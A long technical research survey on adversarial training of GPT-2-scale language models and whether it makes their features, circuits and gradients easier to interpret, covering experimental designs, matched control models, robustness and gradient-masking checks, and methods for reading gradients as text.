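Hidden-layer attacks therefore made the difference more concentrated, while embedding attacks left it close to the original. But a more concentrated difference is not necessarily easier to understand. Most of the increase came from the second direction, so a single direction accounted for a smaller share of what the two captured together. In plots of the activations, harmful and harmless requests also appeared to have become harder to separate.

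The cause is also uncertain because the original model received no further training and the comparison included no adapter trained on the same data without attacks. The embedding-trained model is a partial control because its adapter training did not produce the same concentration, but Abbas and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each method. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the directions may partly represent differences in topic or phrasing.

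### Comparing the options

| Stage | What training can change | Main threat to validity | Necessary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | All features, from the beginning | The model may lack the chosen behaviour or learn more slowly under attack. | A standard model with the same starting weights and text, with several repetitions |
| Continued training of all weights | Any existing feature, but perhaps slowly | A null result may mean that training was too short or gentle. | A standard model with the same further training |
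| Full fine-tuning on a task | Any weight, with most pressure on features useful for the task | Narrow data can add or erase features without attacks. | The same fine-tuning without attacks, plus measurements before fine-tuning |
| Low-rank adapters | A limited number of directions in each adapted matrix | The limit may prevent features from changing. | The same adapter and data without attacks, at several ranks |

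For a first test on GPT-2 Small, continued training is the most practical choice because the model already has behaviours to study. A positive result would show that adversarial training can make existing features clearer, but a negative result would not rule out that it would have helped during pretraining.

### A two-by-two design

To resolve this, an experimenter can vary the two stages separately. Starting from the same weights, one model goes through standard pretraining and another through robust pretraining. The experimenter then copies each model and continues training both copies on the same text, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. The four resulting models are called SS, SR, RS and RR, where the first letter stands for pretraining and the second for later training, with S for standard and R for robust.

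| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| SR with SS | The effect of late attacks on features that formed normally |
| RS with SS | The part of robust pretraining's effect that survives ordinary training |
| RR with RS | The effect of continuing the attacks on features that formed under attack |
| RR with SR | The effect of robust pretraining when both models finish with adversarial training |

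If $M$ is an interpretability score, the interaction between the stages is:

$$I=(M_{RR}-M_{RS})-(M_{SR}-M_{SS})$$

When $I$ is zero, late attacks have the same effect however the model was pretrained. If RS and RR have clearer features while SR resembles SS, the timing of the attacks probably matters, and null results from fine-tuned models are weak evidence about robust pretraining. If SR and RR have clearer features while RS resembles SS, the most recent training matters most, and continued training would be a good substitute for pretraining with attacks.

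The closest precedent is *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), which applied attacks during pretraining, continued training and fine-tuning. Continued training with attacks improved RoBERTa, a BERT-like model already trained on a very large amount of text, while ordinary continued training did not. Attacks can therefore still affect a model late in training, but the study measured accuracy and robustness, not interpretability.

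In this design, the experimenter has to pretrain both the standard and the robust model rather than use OpenAI's checkpoint as the standard one, because no robust model exists with the same starting weights and training text as the checkpoint. With 9.9 billion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion of later training, one set of four models would cost about 240 dollars at the prices assumed earlier. Both pretrained models must also be able to do any task chosen for the circuit test, which may require pretraining them on more text.

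With these budgets, robust pretraining also includes almost ten times as many attacked tokens as robust continued training, so it might have a larger effect because it contains more attacks. Two additional pretraining runs, one with attacks only during the first billion tokens and the other only during the last billion, could separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Researchers should also measure the first model immediately after its attacks end, since later ordinary training could erase their effect.

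## Building matched control models and confirming robustness

Each of these comparisons needs a matched control, a model that differs from the robust one only in the factor under test. Each comparison also needs evidence that the robust model really is robust, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

### What the two models must share

Elimadi set up the GPT-2 experiment in a way that makes matching easy. Besides the starting weights, the text and its order, the models shared an optimiser, a learning-rate schedule, a weight decay and a random seed. They also shared one formula for the loss:

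$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the original text and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the attacked text. The robust models used an $\alpha$ of 0.2 or 0.5, and an $\alpha$ of zero gives the standard model. An experimenter can therefore train both kinds of model with the same code and change only $\alpha$ and the attack radius, which helps avoid accidental differences.

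The same settings can still affect the two models differently. Elimadi shortened any gradient longer than 1, a common precaution called clipping. Attacked text may produce longer gradients than ordinary text, so clipping may change more of the robust model's updates. The best learning rate may also differ between the models. Experimenters should record how often clipping happens and try the same few learning rates on both models, rather than tuning only the robust one.

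The standard model should also have anything that keeps the attack meaningful, such as normalised embeddings. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) normalised the embeddings of both models for a fair comparison. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, normalisation alone changed the error on film reviews only from 7.33% to 7.39%, but it could affect features more than accuracy.

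### Equal text, equal compute or equal loss

Experimenters cannot match the robust and standard models on training text, compute and loss all at once, and they answer a different question depending on which one they match. Training both models on the same text takes 8.7 times as much compute for the robust one. With equal compute, the standard model trains on 8.7 times as much text. Matching the models' loss on ordinary text means stopping them at different points in training.

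| What is equal | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text and number of updates | The robust model uses more compute. | Does adding attacks to a training run change the features? |
| Compute | The standard model reads more text. | Do attacks improve features more than spending the same money on more text? |
| Loss on ordinary text | The models have had different amounts of training. | Are the robust model's features different from those of an equally good standard model? |

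For the scientific question, the best main comparison is between models trained on equal amounts of text, because the additional compute is part of the treatment. An equal-compute control is useful when someone claims that adversarial training is worth the extra compute. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* included one. It trained BERT for 1 million updates, with attacks during the second half, and compared it with a standard BERT trained for 1.6 million updates, which took about as long. On a question-answering test, the standard model scored 88.5 after 1 million updates and 89.6 after 1.6 million, while the adversarially trained model scored 90.8. Longer ordinary training therefore produced almost half of the gain. On ANLI, a set of reasoning problems written to fool language models, longer ordinary training produced only 0.4 points of the 2.7-point gain.

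Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a stricter rule. Their method trains a network against the worst small change to its weights, which takes two gradient calculations per update. They let the standard networks train for twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of the short and long runs. Reporting only the better run suits accuracy, where higher is always better. In an interpretability experiment it would be safer to report both, because training on more text can make features easier or harder to interpret.

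To match the two models' loss on ordinary text, the experimenter can stop training the standard model early, at the checkpoint where its loss equals the robust model's. This works for pretraining, where the loss starts high and falls. But in continued training, the original checkpoint may already have a lower loss than the robust model ever reaches, so there may be no standard checkpoint that matches.

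In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models with several attack radii, tested many checkpoints from each run, and plotted clean performance against robustness. This let them compare ranges of trade-offs instead of one chosen pair of models. An interpretability experiment could plot an interpretability score against clean loss in the same way. If checkpoints from the standard and robust runs fall on one curve, clean loss alone could explain any difference in interpretability. If the robust checkpoints lie clearly off the standard curve, clean loss alone probably can't explain the difference.

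### Matching on competence

Circuit tests require both models to be equally good at the chosen behaviour. Suppose three attention heads in the standard model each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and adversarial training removes two of them. The robust model's circuit is a third of the size, but only because the model has lost most of the behaviour.

Elimadi's results on the Greater-Than task show why matched control models matter. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the other years, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The standard model scored 0.671 and the most robust model 0.442. The robust model also activated 36% fewer autoencoder features on this task, which could mean either a tidier mechanism or a weaker behaviour. Elimadi therefore did not treat the task as an independent test.

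The main test used the "Anna and Tom" prompts, on which every continually trained model was between 99.4% and 99.6% accurate. But accuracy only measures how often the right name scores higher than the wrong one. If the right name's logit leads by 4 on every prompt in one model and by 1 in another, both are 100% accurate. The first model assigns the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one ($e^4$), and the second only 2.7 times ($e^1$). Faithfulness scores can also hide this difference, because researchers divide by each model's own lead. A circuit with 90% faithfulness recovers a lead of 3.6 in the first model and 0.9 in the second.

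Experimenters should match the two models' margins as well as their accuracy, using the same prompts for both. Some prompts are harder for any model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt removes much of this variation. If the margins differ, experimenters can choose a standard checkpoint or a weaker robust model with a similar average margin. They can also keep only the prompts on which the margins are close, although these prompts may be unusual.

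A model's margin can shrink without its mechanism getting weaker. For example, halving all of a model's output scores makes it less confident but leaves its ranking of tokens unchanged. To check for this, experimenters can rescale each model's scores by the single factor that gives the lowest loss on ordinary text, then compare the margins again.

### Is the worst case necessary?

A robust model trains on shifted embeddings, so its features might change because of the shifts themselves rather than because an attacker chose their direction. Training a third model on random shifts of the same length can test this.

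A control model trained with random noise is worth including because noise can make a network's activations sparser even without an attacker. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct image data to which they had added random noise. As the noise increased, fewer neurons responded to each input, and in networks trained on raw pixels many neurons came to detect edges, like cells in the visual system. Noise can switch a neuron on by mistake if its input is close to its threshold, so the network learned to keep most neurons far below it. GPT-2 has no such sharp threshold, so the effect may be weaker there.

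In other text experiments, random noise reduced error much less than adversarial training did. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, random shifts to the embeddings lowered the error on film reviews from 7.39% to 7.20%, while adversarial shifts lowered it to 6.21%. "Bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the standard and noise-trained models, but only the 19th nearest after adversarial training. These models were trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so a model trained to predict the next word might not separate "good" and "bad" as much.

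The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains why noise is weak. Suppose a passage has $n$ tokens with embeddings of $d$ dimensions, and the loss gradient at each token has length $g$. An attacker who shifts every embedding by $\varepsilon$ along its gradient raises the loss by about $n\varepsilon g$. A random shift is nearly at right angles to the gradient and changes the loss by only about $\varepsilon g/\sqrt{d}$, up or down. Over $n$ tokens, these changes partly cancel and typically add up to $\varepsilon g\sqrt{n/d}$. The ratio between the two effects is:

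$$\frac{n\varepsilon g}{\varepsilon g\sqrt{n/d}}=\sqrt{nd}$$

For 1,024 tokens and 768 dimensions, the ratio is about 890. This is only a rough guide because real losses are curved. However, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) also found that random shifts hardly fooled a classifier, even when they were longer than the adversarial ones.

Random noise of the same length as the attack's shifts may leave GPT-2 almost unchanged. If only the robust model's features improve, either the direction of the shifts matters or the noise was too weak. A second noise model can help separate these explanations if its radius is large enough for random shifts to raise the original model's loss as much as the attack does. A longer random shift still usually leaves an embedding closest to its own token, because the shift is almost at right angles to the direction of any other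 token.

The noise should also be new for every batch. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) found that image classifiers trained this way had a similar pattern of errors to adversarially trained ones, while classifiers trained on images with noise added once, before training, did not.

### Smoothness and weight penalties

Adversarial training might also work simply by making the loss change more slowly around each input. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is approximately:

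$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\lVert\nabla_{x_i}L\rVert_2$$

The sum adds the lengths of the gradients at each token's embedding. An experimenter can train a model to minimise the right-hand side directly, without searching for attacks. If this model's features match the robust model's, smoothness is probably enough to produce them.

The noise models are still needed alongside this control. Bricken and colleagues report that a smoothness penalty on the network's outputs did not produce sparse activity or edge detectors, even though a common approximation treats training on small amounts of noise as ordinary training plus this penalty.

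Training on attacks could also lead a model to learn smaller weights, which might themselves affect its features. Researchers could test this by training a standard model with stronger weight decay, adjusted until its weights are about as large as the robust model's.

| Control | What it would suggest if its features matched the robust model's | Approximate cost for GPT-2 Small, 1 billion tokens |
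|---|---|---|
| Random shifts of the same length | Any small shift is enough. | 4 dollars |
| Random shifts that raise the loss as much as the attack | The difficulty of the shifted text matters, not the direction of the shifts. | 4 dollars |
| Gradient penalty | Local smoothness is enough. | 4 dollars |
| Stronger weight decay | Smaller weights are enough. | 2 dollars |
| Early-stopped standard model | The robust model resembles a less trained model. | Nothing beyond the standard run |

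All these controls together cost less than one more robust run.

### Measuring robustness and varying the dose

Elimadi measured robustness by attack susceptibility, the amount by which an attack raises the loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 3.1 on clean text and 4.7 under attack, so its susceptibility is the difference, 1.6. Model B, with losses of 3.3 and 3.7, has a susceptibility of 0.4. Model C, with losses of 4.5 and 4.6, has the lowest susceptibility, 0.1, but predicts attacked text much worse than model B. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a susceptibility of zero. Susceptibility therefore means little without the clean loss. Experimenters should also attack every model with the same radius, whatever radius they used in training.

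A dose series is a set of models trained with attacks of increasing strength. If attacks cause a change in features, stronger attacks should usually cause a larger change. Elimadi's series varied the radius and the weight $\alpha$ given to attacked text. In the table, the "one-step gap" is the difference between the losses under the ten-step and one-step attacks. The last column shows the average error of sparse autoencoders trained on each model's activations.

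| Radius | $\alpha$ | Susceptibility | One-step gap | Greater-Than score | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 | 0.671 | 1.153 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 0.609 | 1.132 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.104 | 0.584 | 1.128 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 0.554 | 1.124 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 0.559 | 1.143 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.057 | 0.500 | 1.130 |
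| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 0.442 | 1.126 |

The Greater-Than score falls almost steadily as the models become more robust, so the most robust model is also the hardest to match on competence. All six robust models have a lower autoencoder error than the standard one, but among those six, error and susceptibility are almost unrelated (correlation 0.17). A larger radius lowers the error, while a larger $\alpha$ raises it, even though both make the model more robust. Two of the models have practically the same susceptibility (0.495 and 0.494), yet their errors differ by 0.019, which is about 70% of the difference in error between the standard model and the most robust one.

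Elimadi describes this as a small irregularity in a general trend. It is too large to come from randomness in training the autoencoders, but it could come from randomness in training the language models, since Elimadi trained only one language model per setting. If it is real, something other than robustness affects how easily activations decompose.

The weakest attack also produced almost 80% of the total fall in error. A future series should include radii of 1% and 2.5% to show whether the effect grows gradually or appears as soon as training includes any shifts. The noise models would help explain a sudden change.

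### When robustness is false

A low susceptibility can also mean that the attack failed. PGD follows gradients, so it misses a harmful shift within the allowed radius if the loss is flat around the original embedding and rises steeply only further out. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine published defences for image classifiers depended on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not depend on it.

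Gradient masking could distort the circuits as well as the robustness score, because many methods for finding circuits, including the one Elimadi used, rank connections by their gradients. Features can also become sparser and cause masking at the same time. Bricken and colleagues warn that both noise and sparse activity can make gradient attacks fail, so experimenters should test the noise-trained models for masking too.

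Elimadi checked for masking by requiring the losses under the one-step and ten-step attacks to differ by no more than 0.10 nats. Four of the six robust models passed. This check catches the failure of one-step training, where the gap was more than 23 nats, but it misses masking that stops both attacks. If the gradients were zero everywhere, neither attack would raise the loss and the gap would be zero. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since a gap of 0.104 failed and one of 0.087 passed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which supports reporting the gap itself. The sign of the gap also matters, because a one-step attack that does better than a ten-step one is a classic symptom of masking, while a small gap in the other direction is normal.

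The most useful next test is a stronger attack. Elimadi used the same ten-step attack for training and testing, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. An experimenter could run 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and keep the highest loss for each passage. For GPT-2 Small, running this on 100,000 tokens of text would cost about 30 cents. If susceptibility keeps rising as the number of steps increases, the ten-step figure was too low.

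Increasing the radius is another simple test. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs of healthy gradients, including that an attack with no size limit always succeeds. For GPT-2, a very large radius should push the loss past 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing. If the loss levels off well below that, the attack isn't working properly.

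Athalye and colleagues also recommend random search, because random shifts should not reveal failures that gradient attacks miss. This test is easy to pass with embeddings because almost no random shift points in a harmful direction, which is also why noise is a weak form of training. A transferred attack is more informative. The experimenter calculates shifts that harm the standard model, then adds them to the robust model's embeddings. Since the two models started from the same weights, many of these shifts should still point in harmful directions. If they raise the robust model's loss more than a direct attack of the same radius does, gradient masking is likely.

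The last test changes real text in ways that were absent from training, such as typos and synonym swaps. If the attacker chooses each change by measuring the loss instead of following a gradient, gradient masking cannot affect the result. These changes can also reveal weaknesses that the training introduced. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier against ordinary pixel attacks and found that, at most checkpoints, it was more vulnerable to 18 other kinds of attack than before the fine-tuning. A language model could likewise learn to resist shifted embeddings but become worse at handling typos.

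## Reading gradients when the input is text

Once a model has passed these robustness checks, the experimenter can measure its interpretability. Readable gradients were the clearest result in image networks, but they are the hardest to carry over to text.

An image classifier's input gradient has one number for each pixel and colour channel, so software can display it as a picture. Adding a little of the gradient to an image gives another image, which is why a photograph of a dog can gradually turn into a cat. GPT-2 Small's gradient for a 20-token passage is a list of 768 numbers for each token. The order of the numbers in a list means nothing to a reader, and adding some of the gradient to the embedding of "dog" gives a point that matches no word. Researchers have to convert the gradient into words or a heat map before anyone can judge it, and what people then read may come from the conversion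 method rather than the model.

### Turning gradients into words

The simplest method gives each token one score. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, define the importance of token $i$ as:

$$a_i=\frac{|\nabla_{x_i}L\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla_{x_j}L\cdot x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $L$ is the loss on the model's own prediction. The dot product estimates how much the loss would change if the embedding shrank to zero. The scores add up to 1, so they can be used to shade the words in a heat map. The heat map shows which words matter, but it lacks what made the cat pictures striking, which is that they showed what the input would have to become.

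Another option is to take a step along the gradient and look up the nearest token. A short step nearly always returns the original token, because embeddings lie far apart. A long step may return a new token, but the gradient only describes the loss near the starting point.

Nearest tokens can also be misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts, sequences of adjustable vectors added to the input, to make GPT-2 Large classify text. They also trained the vectors to stay close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, although the nearest tokens had a 98% overlap with the unrelated text. A prompt that classifies reviews could therefore read like instructions for a different task. Such vectors may be rare unless someone searches for them. They should be harder to find for a model that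 withstands shifted embeddings, and an experimenter could check this by repeating the procedure on the standard and robust models at equal distances from the text.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, projected gradients through the output matrix, which normally turns the final activations into a score for every token. They calculated the gradients that would teach GPT-2 Small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". In most layers, the projection gave "Paris" or related words such as "Macron". This looks like a readable gradient, but their own mathematics explains much of it. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of token $k$, $D_k$ is its vector in the output matrix and $t$ is the target token, the gradient at the final activations $h$ is roughly:

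$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_k p_kD_k-D_t$$

"Paris" starts with a low probability, so the last term dominates. Reversing the gradient's sign and projecting it returns "Paris" because the experimenter put "Paris" into the loss. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the same vector also passes back to earlier layers. A standard and a robust model would probably both give "Paris". The projection also works worst in the earliest layers, which are closest to the input.

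The nearest counterpart to Engstrom's feature pictures is text optimised to activate a neuron. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) did this with five-word phrases. For one neuron, the phrases covered both horse racing and motorbike racing, while a search through existing text had found only horse racing. But unrestricted optimisation usually produces gibberish. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that for any next token, there are probably exponentially many nonsense sequences that make it likely. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimises vectors instead of tokens, but then someone has to find words for the vectors.

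*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searched for prompts that were both fluent and highly activating. The fluency comes partly from the search, whereas Engstrom's pictures were convincing because nothing in the search pushed them to look natural. Encouraging fluency can also make a search less successful. When *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) looked for prompts with the same effect as a given one, a penalty on unnatural text made the match worse. In *ADAPT* (2026), a similar penalty did not significantly change how interpretable people found the prompts.

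| Method | What may not come from the model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Importance per token | The comparison with a zero embedding | Replace the words and measure the real change in loss. |
| Nearest token | The choice of step length and distance measure | Put the suggested word into the text and run the model. |
| Projection through the output matrix | The target token, which is already in the loss | Remove the target's direction before projecting. |
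| Optimised text | Fluency, if the search rewards it | Run the same search on both models without a fluency reward. |

### Robustness off the data manifold

A theory of why robust image classifiers have readable gradients would help predict whether language models have them too. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) make the common assumption that natural images lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along this surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something like static. They propose that gradients look meaningful when a model reacts less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

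Suppose $f(x)$ is the score for one class and $u$ is a small random change of equal average size in every direction. Let $P_\perp$ keep only the part of a change that points off the surface. A small change alters the score by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, so:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P_\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert P_\perp\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

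The left side measures how much of the model's sensitivity is to changes off the surface, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the surface. The two are equal for very small changes, so being robust to such changes off the surface is the same as having gradients that point along it.

This doesn't explain why adversarial training produces that property, since the attacker can change the input in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, but can lose sensitivity off the surface without becoming less accurate. They support this with experiments rather than a full proof. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, moderate robust training reduced sensitivity off the surface and left sensitivity along it about the same. Stronger robust training reduced both, and accuracy fell sharply.

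The researchers measured how readable the classifiers' gradients were by comparing them with the gradients of a diffusion model, which generates images. They used a similarity score that matches human judgement well, and similarity was highest at intermediate robustness. If the same holds for text, an experiment that tests only the most robust model could miss the effect, which is another reason to train models at a range of robustness levels.

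But the theory is of little use for the input of a language model. Token embeddings are isolated points, so no direction from them runs along the data. Every change is therefore off the surface, and both sides of the equation equal 1 for every model, robust or not.

Token embeddings do not appear to lie on a smooth, gently curved surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested for one by counting the tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token. On such a surface of dimension $d$, the count should grow roughly as $r^d$. In GPT-2 and three larger models, the exponent changed too abruptly around some tokens to fit this pattern. In GPT-2, these were tokens that can appear only at the beginning of a word. Robinson and colleagues also proved that longer contexts do not reliably remove such irregularities. Around other tokens the growth looked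 regular, with a dimension of about 53 for "#" in GPT-2, but passing the test does not prove that a surface exists.

The theory may be easier to test in a hidden layer, where different contexts give the same token many different activations. An experimenter could estimate the main directions in which similar activations vary, then measure what share of the gradient's squared length lies along them. With 53 directions out of 768, this share would be about 7% for a random gradient. A higher share in the robust model would support the theory, although people might still be unable to read the gradient.

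### From aligned gradients to robustness

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained image classifiers to have meaningful gradients, without using any adversarial examples:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xf_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

For each class $c$, the second term rewards the model when its gradient points the same way as a chosen target gradient $g(x,c)$. The best targets came from a diffusion model. A cruder target pointed from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of class $c$.

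| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.61% | 0% |
| Gradients aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| Adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% |

Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the model more robust. However, Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients only by eye. The crude targets gave most of the robustness, so the benefit may depend more on consistent gradients than on realistic ones.

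### Inverse Language Modeling

Gabrielli and colleagues tried to apply this idea to language models. In a pilot, they trained a classifier to recognise a review's language and star rating from the activations of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. When they trained the classifier's gradients to point towards another review of the same class, its score under a strong gradient attack rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. The pilot avoided the main difficulty with text, which is that text is discrete, because activations are continuous.

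They give three reasons why the image method doesn't transfer directly to next-token prediction. First, a gradient at one token means little without the rest of the sentence, just as one pixel cannot identify an image. Second, token numbers, unlike pixel values, have no meaning of their own. Third, Ganz's loss needs a gradient for every class, which is ten for CIFAR-10 but would be 50,257 for each GPT-2 prediction.

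Their alternative, Inverse Language Modeling, trains the gradients to identify the input tokens. The model first predicts the next tokens as usual, and the loss gives a gradient at each embedding $e_i$. The model then treats this gradient as if it were a final activation and projects it through the output matrix $W$:

$$\hat y_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\phi_i)\big), \qquad \phi_i=\nabla_{e_i}L\ \ \text{or}\ \ e_i-\nabla_{e_i}L$$

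Here $\hat y_i$ is a set of probabilities for what token $i$ was. The training loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus twice the error of these predictions. For each form of $\phi_i$, Gabrielli and colleagues trained versions of their small story model to reconstruct every token, only masked tokens, or only the first token.

They then ran two tests. In the recovery test, they removed the opening of a passage and used the gradients to reconstruct it backwards from the rest. They scored the reconstruction with F1, which combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of generated tokens that were correct. In the attack test, they searched for a nonsense opening that would make the real continuation more likely than the original opening did. They computed perplexity with a separate Llama model for the successful attack texts and with each network itself for ordinary stories.

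| Tokens to reconstruct | $\phi_i$ | Token recovery (F1) | Attack success | Perplexity of attack texts | Perplexity on ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | – | 19.7% | 95.9% | 17,344 | 4.83 |
| All | Gradient | 0.7% | 88.1% | 8,322 | 5.07 |
| Masked | Gradient | 2.8% | 0.8% | 11,817 | 5.79 |
| First | Gradient | 10.7% | 85.0% | 9,431 | 8.41 |
| All | Embedding minus gradient | 21.2% | 82.8% | 10,929 | 5.08 |
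| Masked | Embedding minus gradient | 0.1% | 85.5% | 10,611 | 5.42 |
| First | Embedding minus gradient | 12.6% | 89.3% | 12,345 | 6.82 |

The model trained to reconstruct all tokens from the embedding minus the gradient did best overall. It cut attack success from 95.9% to 82.8% and performed only slightly worse on ordinary stories, but its token recovery was only 1.5 points above the standard model's. That gain may not reflect more informative gradients, because the test selects the openings with the lowest perplexity, and children's stories share many words. One of the model's reconstructions was about toy cars and towers, but the real opening was about a father gardening with his daughter.

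The training may also have been too easy. When $\phi_i$ includes the embedding $e_i$, it already contains the answer, because the networks use the same matrix for input and output, and projecting an embedding tends to return its own token. A model could therefore reduce this loss by making its gradients small, which would also make it somewhat more robust. The gradient-penalty control would test this explanation.

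Token recovery and robustness were also almost unrelated. Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time against a model that recovered 21.2% of tokens and 85.5% of the time against one that recovered 0.1%. This differs from Ganz's image results, where more meaningful gradients came with more robustness.

Successful attack texts remained unreadable in every version. Their perplexity fell from 17,344 to 10,929, but real openings had a perplexity of about 44. One attack text for the best model began "fere re'age att ApenXapard".

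The 0.8% attack success rate is hard to believe without a check for gradient masking. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training, got the same result and called for a deeper investigation. The attack uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. This model learned to identify masked tokens with its gradients, so the gradients may no longer show which replacements would help an attacker. An attack transferred from another model, or a search guided only by the loss, would test for this.

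### Gradients that mislead

Two models can make nearly identical predictions and have very different gradients. For example, the function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a model's output would hardly change any prediction, yet it could dominate the gradient.

Wang and colleagues did something similar on purpose. They trained a small network to give every answer equal probability while having large gradients at the first word, then merged it with a BERT sentiment classifier. The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The first word had the highest importance score in 8.3% of sentences before merging and 99.5% after.

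Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a zero embedding to the real one, was harder to manipulate because steep rises and falls along the path cancel out. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of sentences before the merger and 2.8% after. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

Nobody would deliberately add such a network to an interpretability experiment, but the last result is still a warning. Adversarial training tends to make gradients smaller, so a minor component could dominate the gradient that remains. Experimenters should use both plain and integrated gradients and check each against the effect of replacing words.

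### Training for consistent explanations

A model that is robust to synonym swaps might also rely on the same words before and after a swap. Chen and Ji (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* with four kinds of text classifier, four datasets and two word-swap attacks. They ranked the words in each text by integrated gradients and compared the rankings before and after the attack using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

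Ordinary adversarial training often made the rankings less consistent. For the two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, consistency fell in 9 of 16 comparisons, rose in 4 and stayed the same in 3. On news articles, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one attack from 11.8% to 30.7%, but consistency, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.39 to 0.25. Chen and Ji collected attacks in a few rounds, and collecting them at every update might give different results.

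The paper's own method, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each word's embedding by its score, and an extra loss term pushes the scores of a word and its substitute together. FLAT made the rankings more consistent than standard training did in all 32 comparisons. On the same news articles, Kendall's tau rose to 0.45 and accuracy under attack rose to 32.3%.

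FLAT partly builds in this consistency by directly training the model to give swapped words similar scores. A consistent explanation can still be wrong. Wang's merged model nearly always highlights the first word, which is consistent but is little help in understanding how the model classifies a review.

### A blind prediction test

A better test of readability is whether gradients help people predict what a model will do. Readers see a passage with two words highlighted, along with the model's predicted next word. They guess which highlighted word, if replaced, would lower the probability of that prediction more. To find the right answer, the experimenter replaces each highlighted word with, say, 20 random words of the same grammatical type, runs the model and averages the resulting probabilities. Some readers also see a heat map of the gradient, and no reader knows which model they are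 judging.

If $A$ is the share of correct answers, the robust model's advantage is:

$$G=(A_{\text{robust, map}}-A_{\text{robust, text}})-(A_{\text{standard, map}}-A_{\text{standard, text}})$$

The text-only scores should be subtracted because a robust model may rely on more sensible words, which would make the model easier to predict even without a map. Another group should see maps from other passages, in case seeing any map makes readers more careful.

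Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so the gradient becomes a more accurate guide to large changes such as replacing a word. The robust model's map could therefore help readers more, and produce a positive $G$, without being any easier to read. To check for this, the experimenter can score a simple rule that always picks the darker word. If readers do no better than the rule, they are probably just comparing shades.

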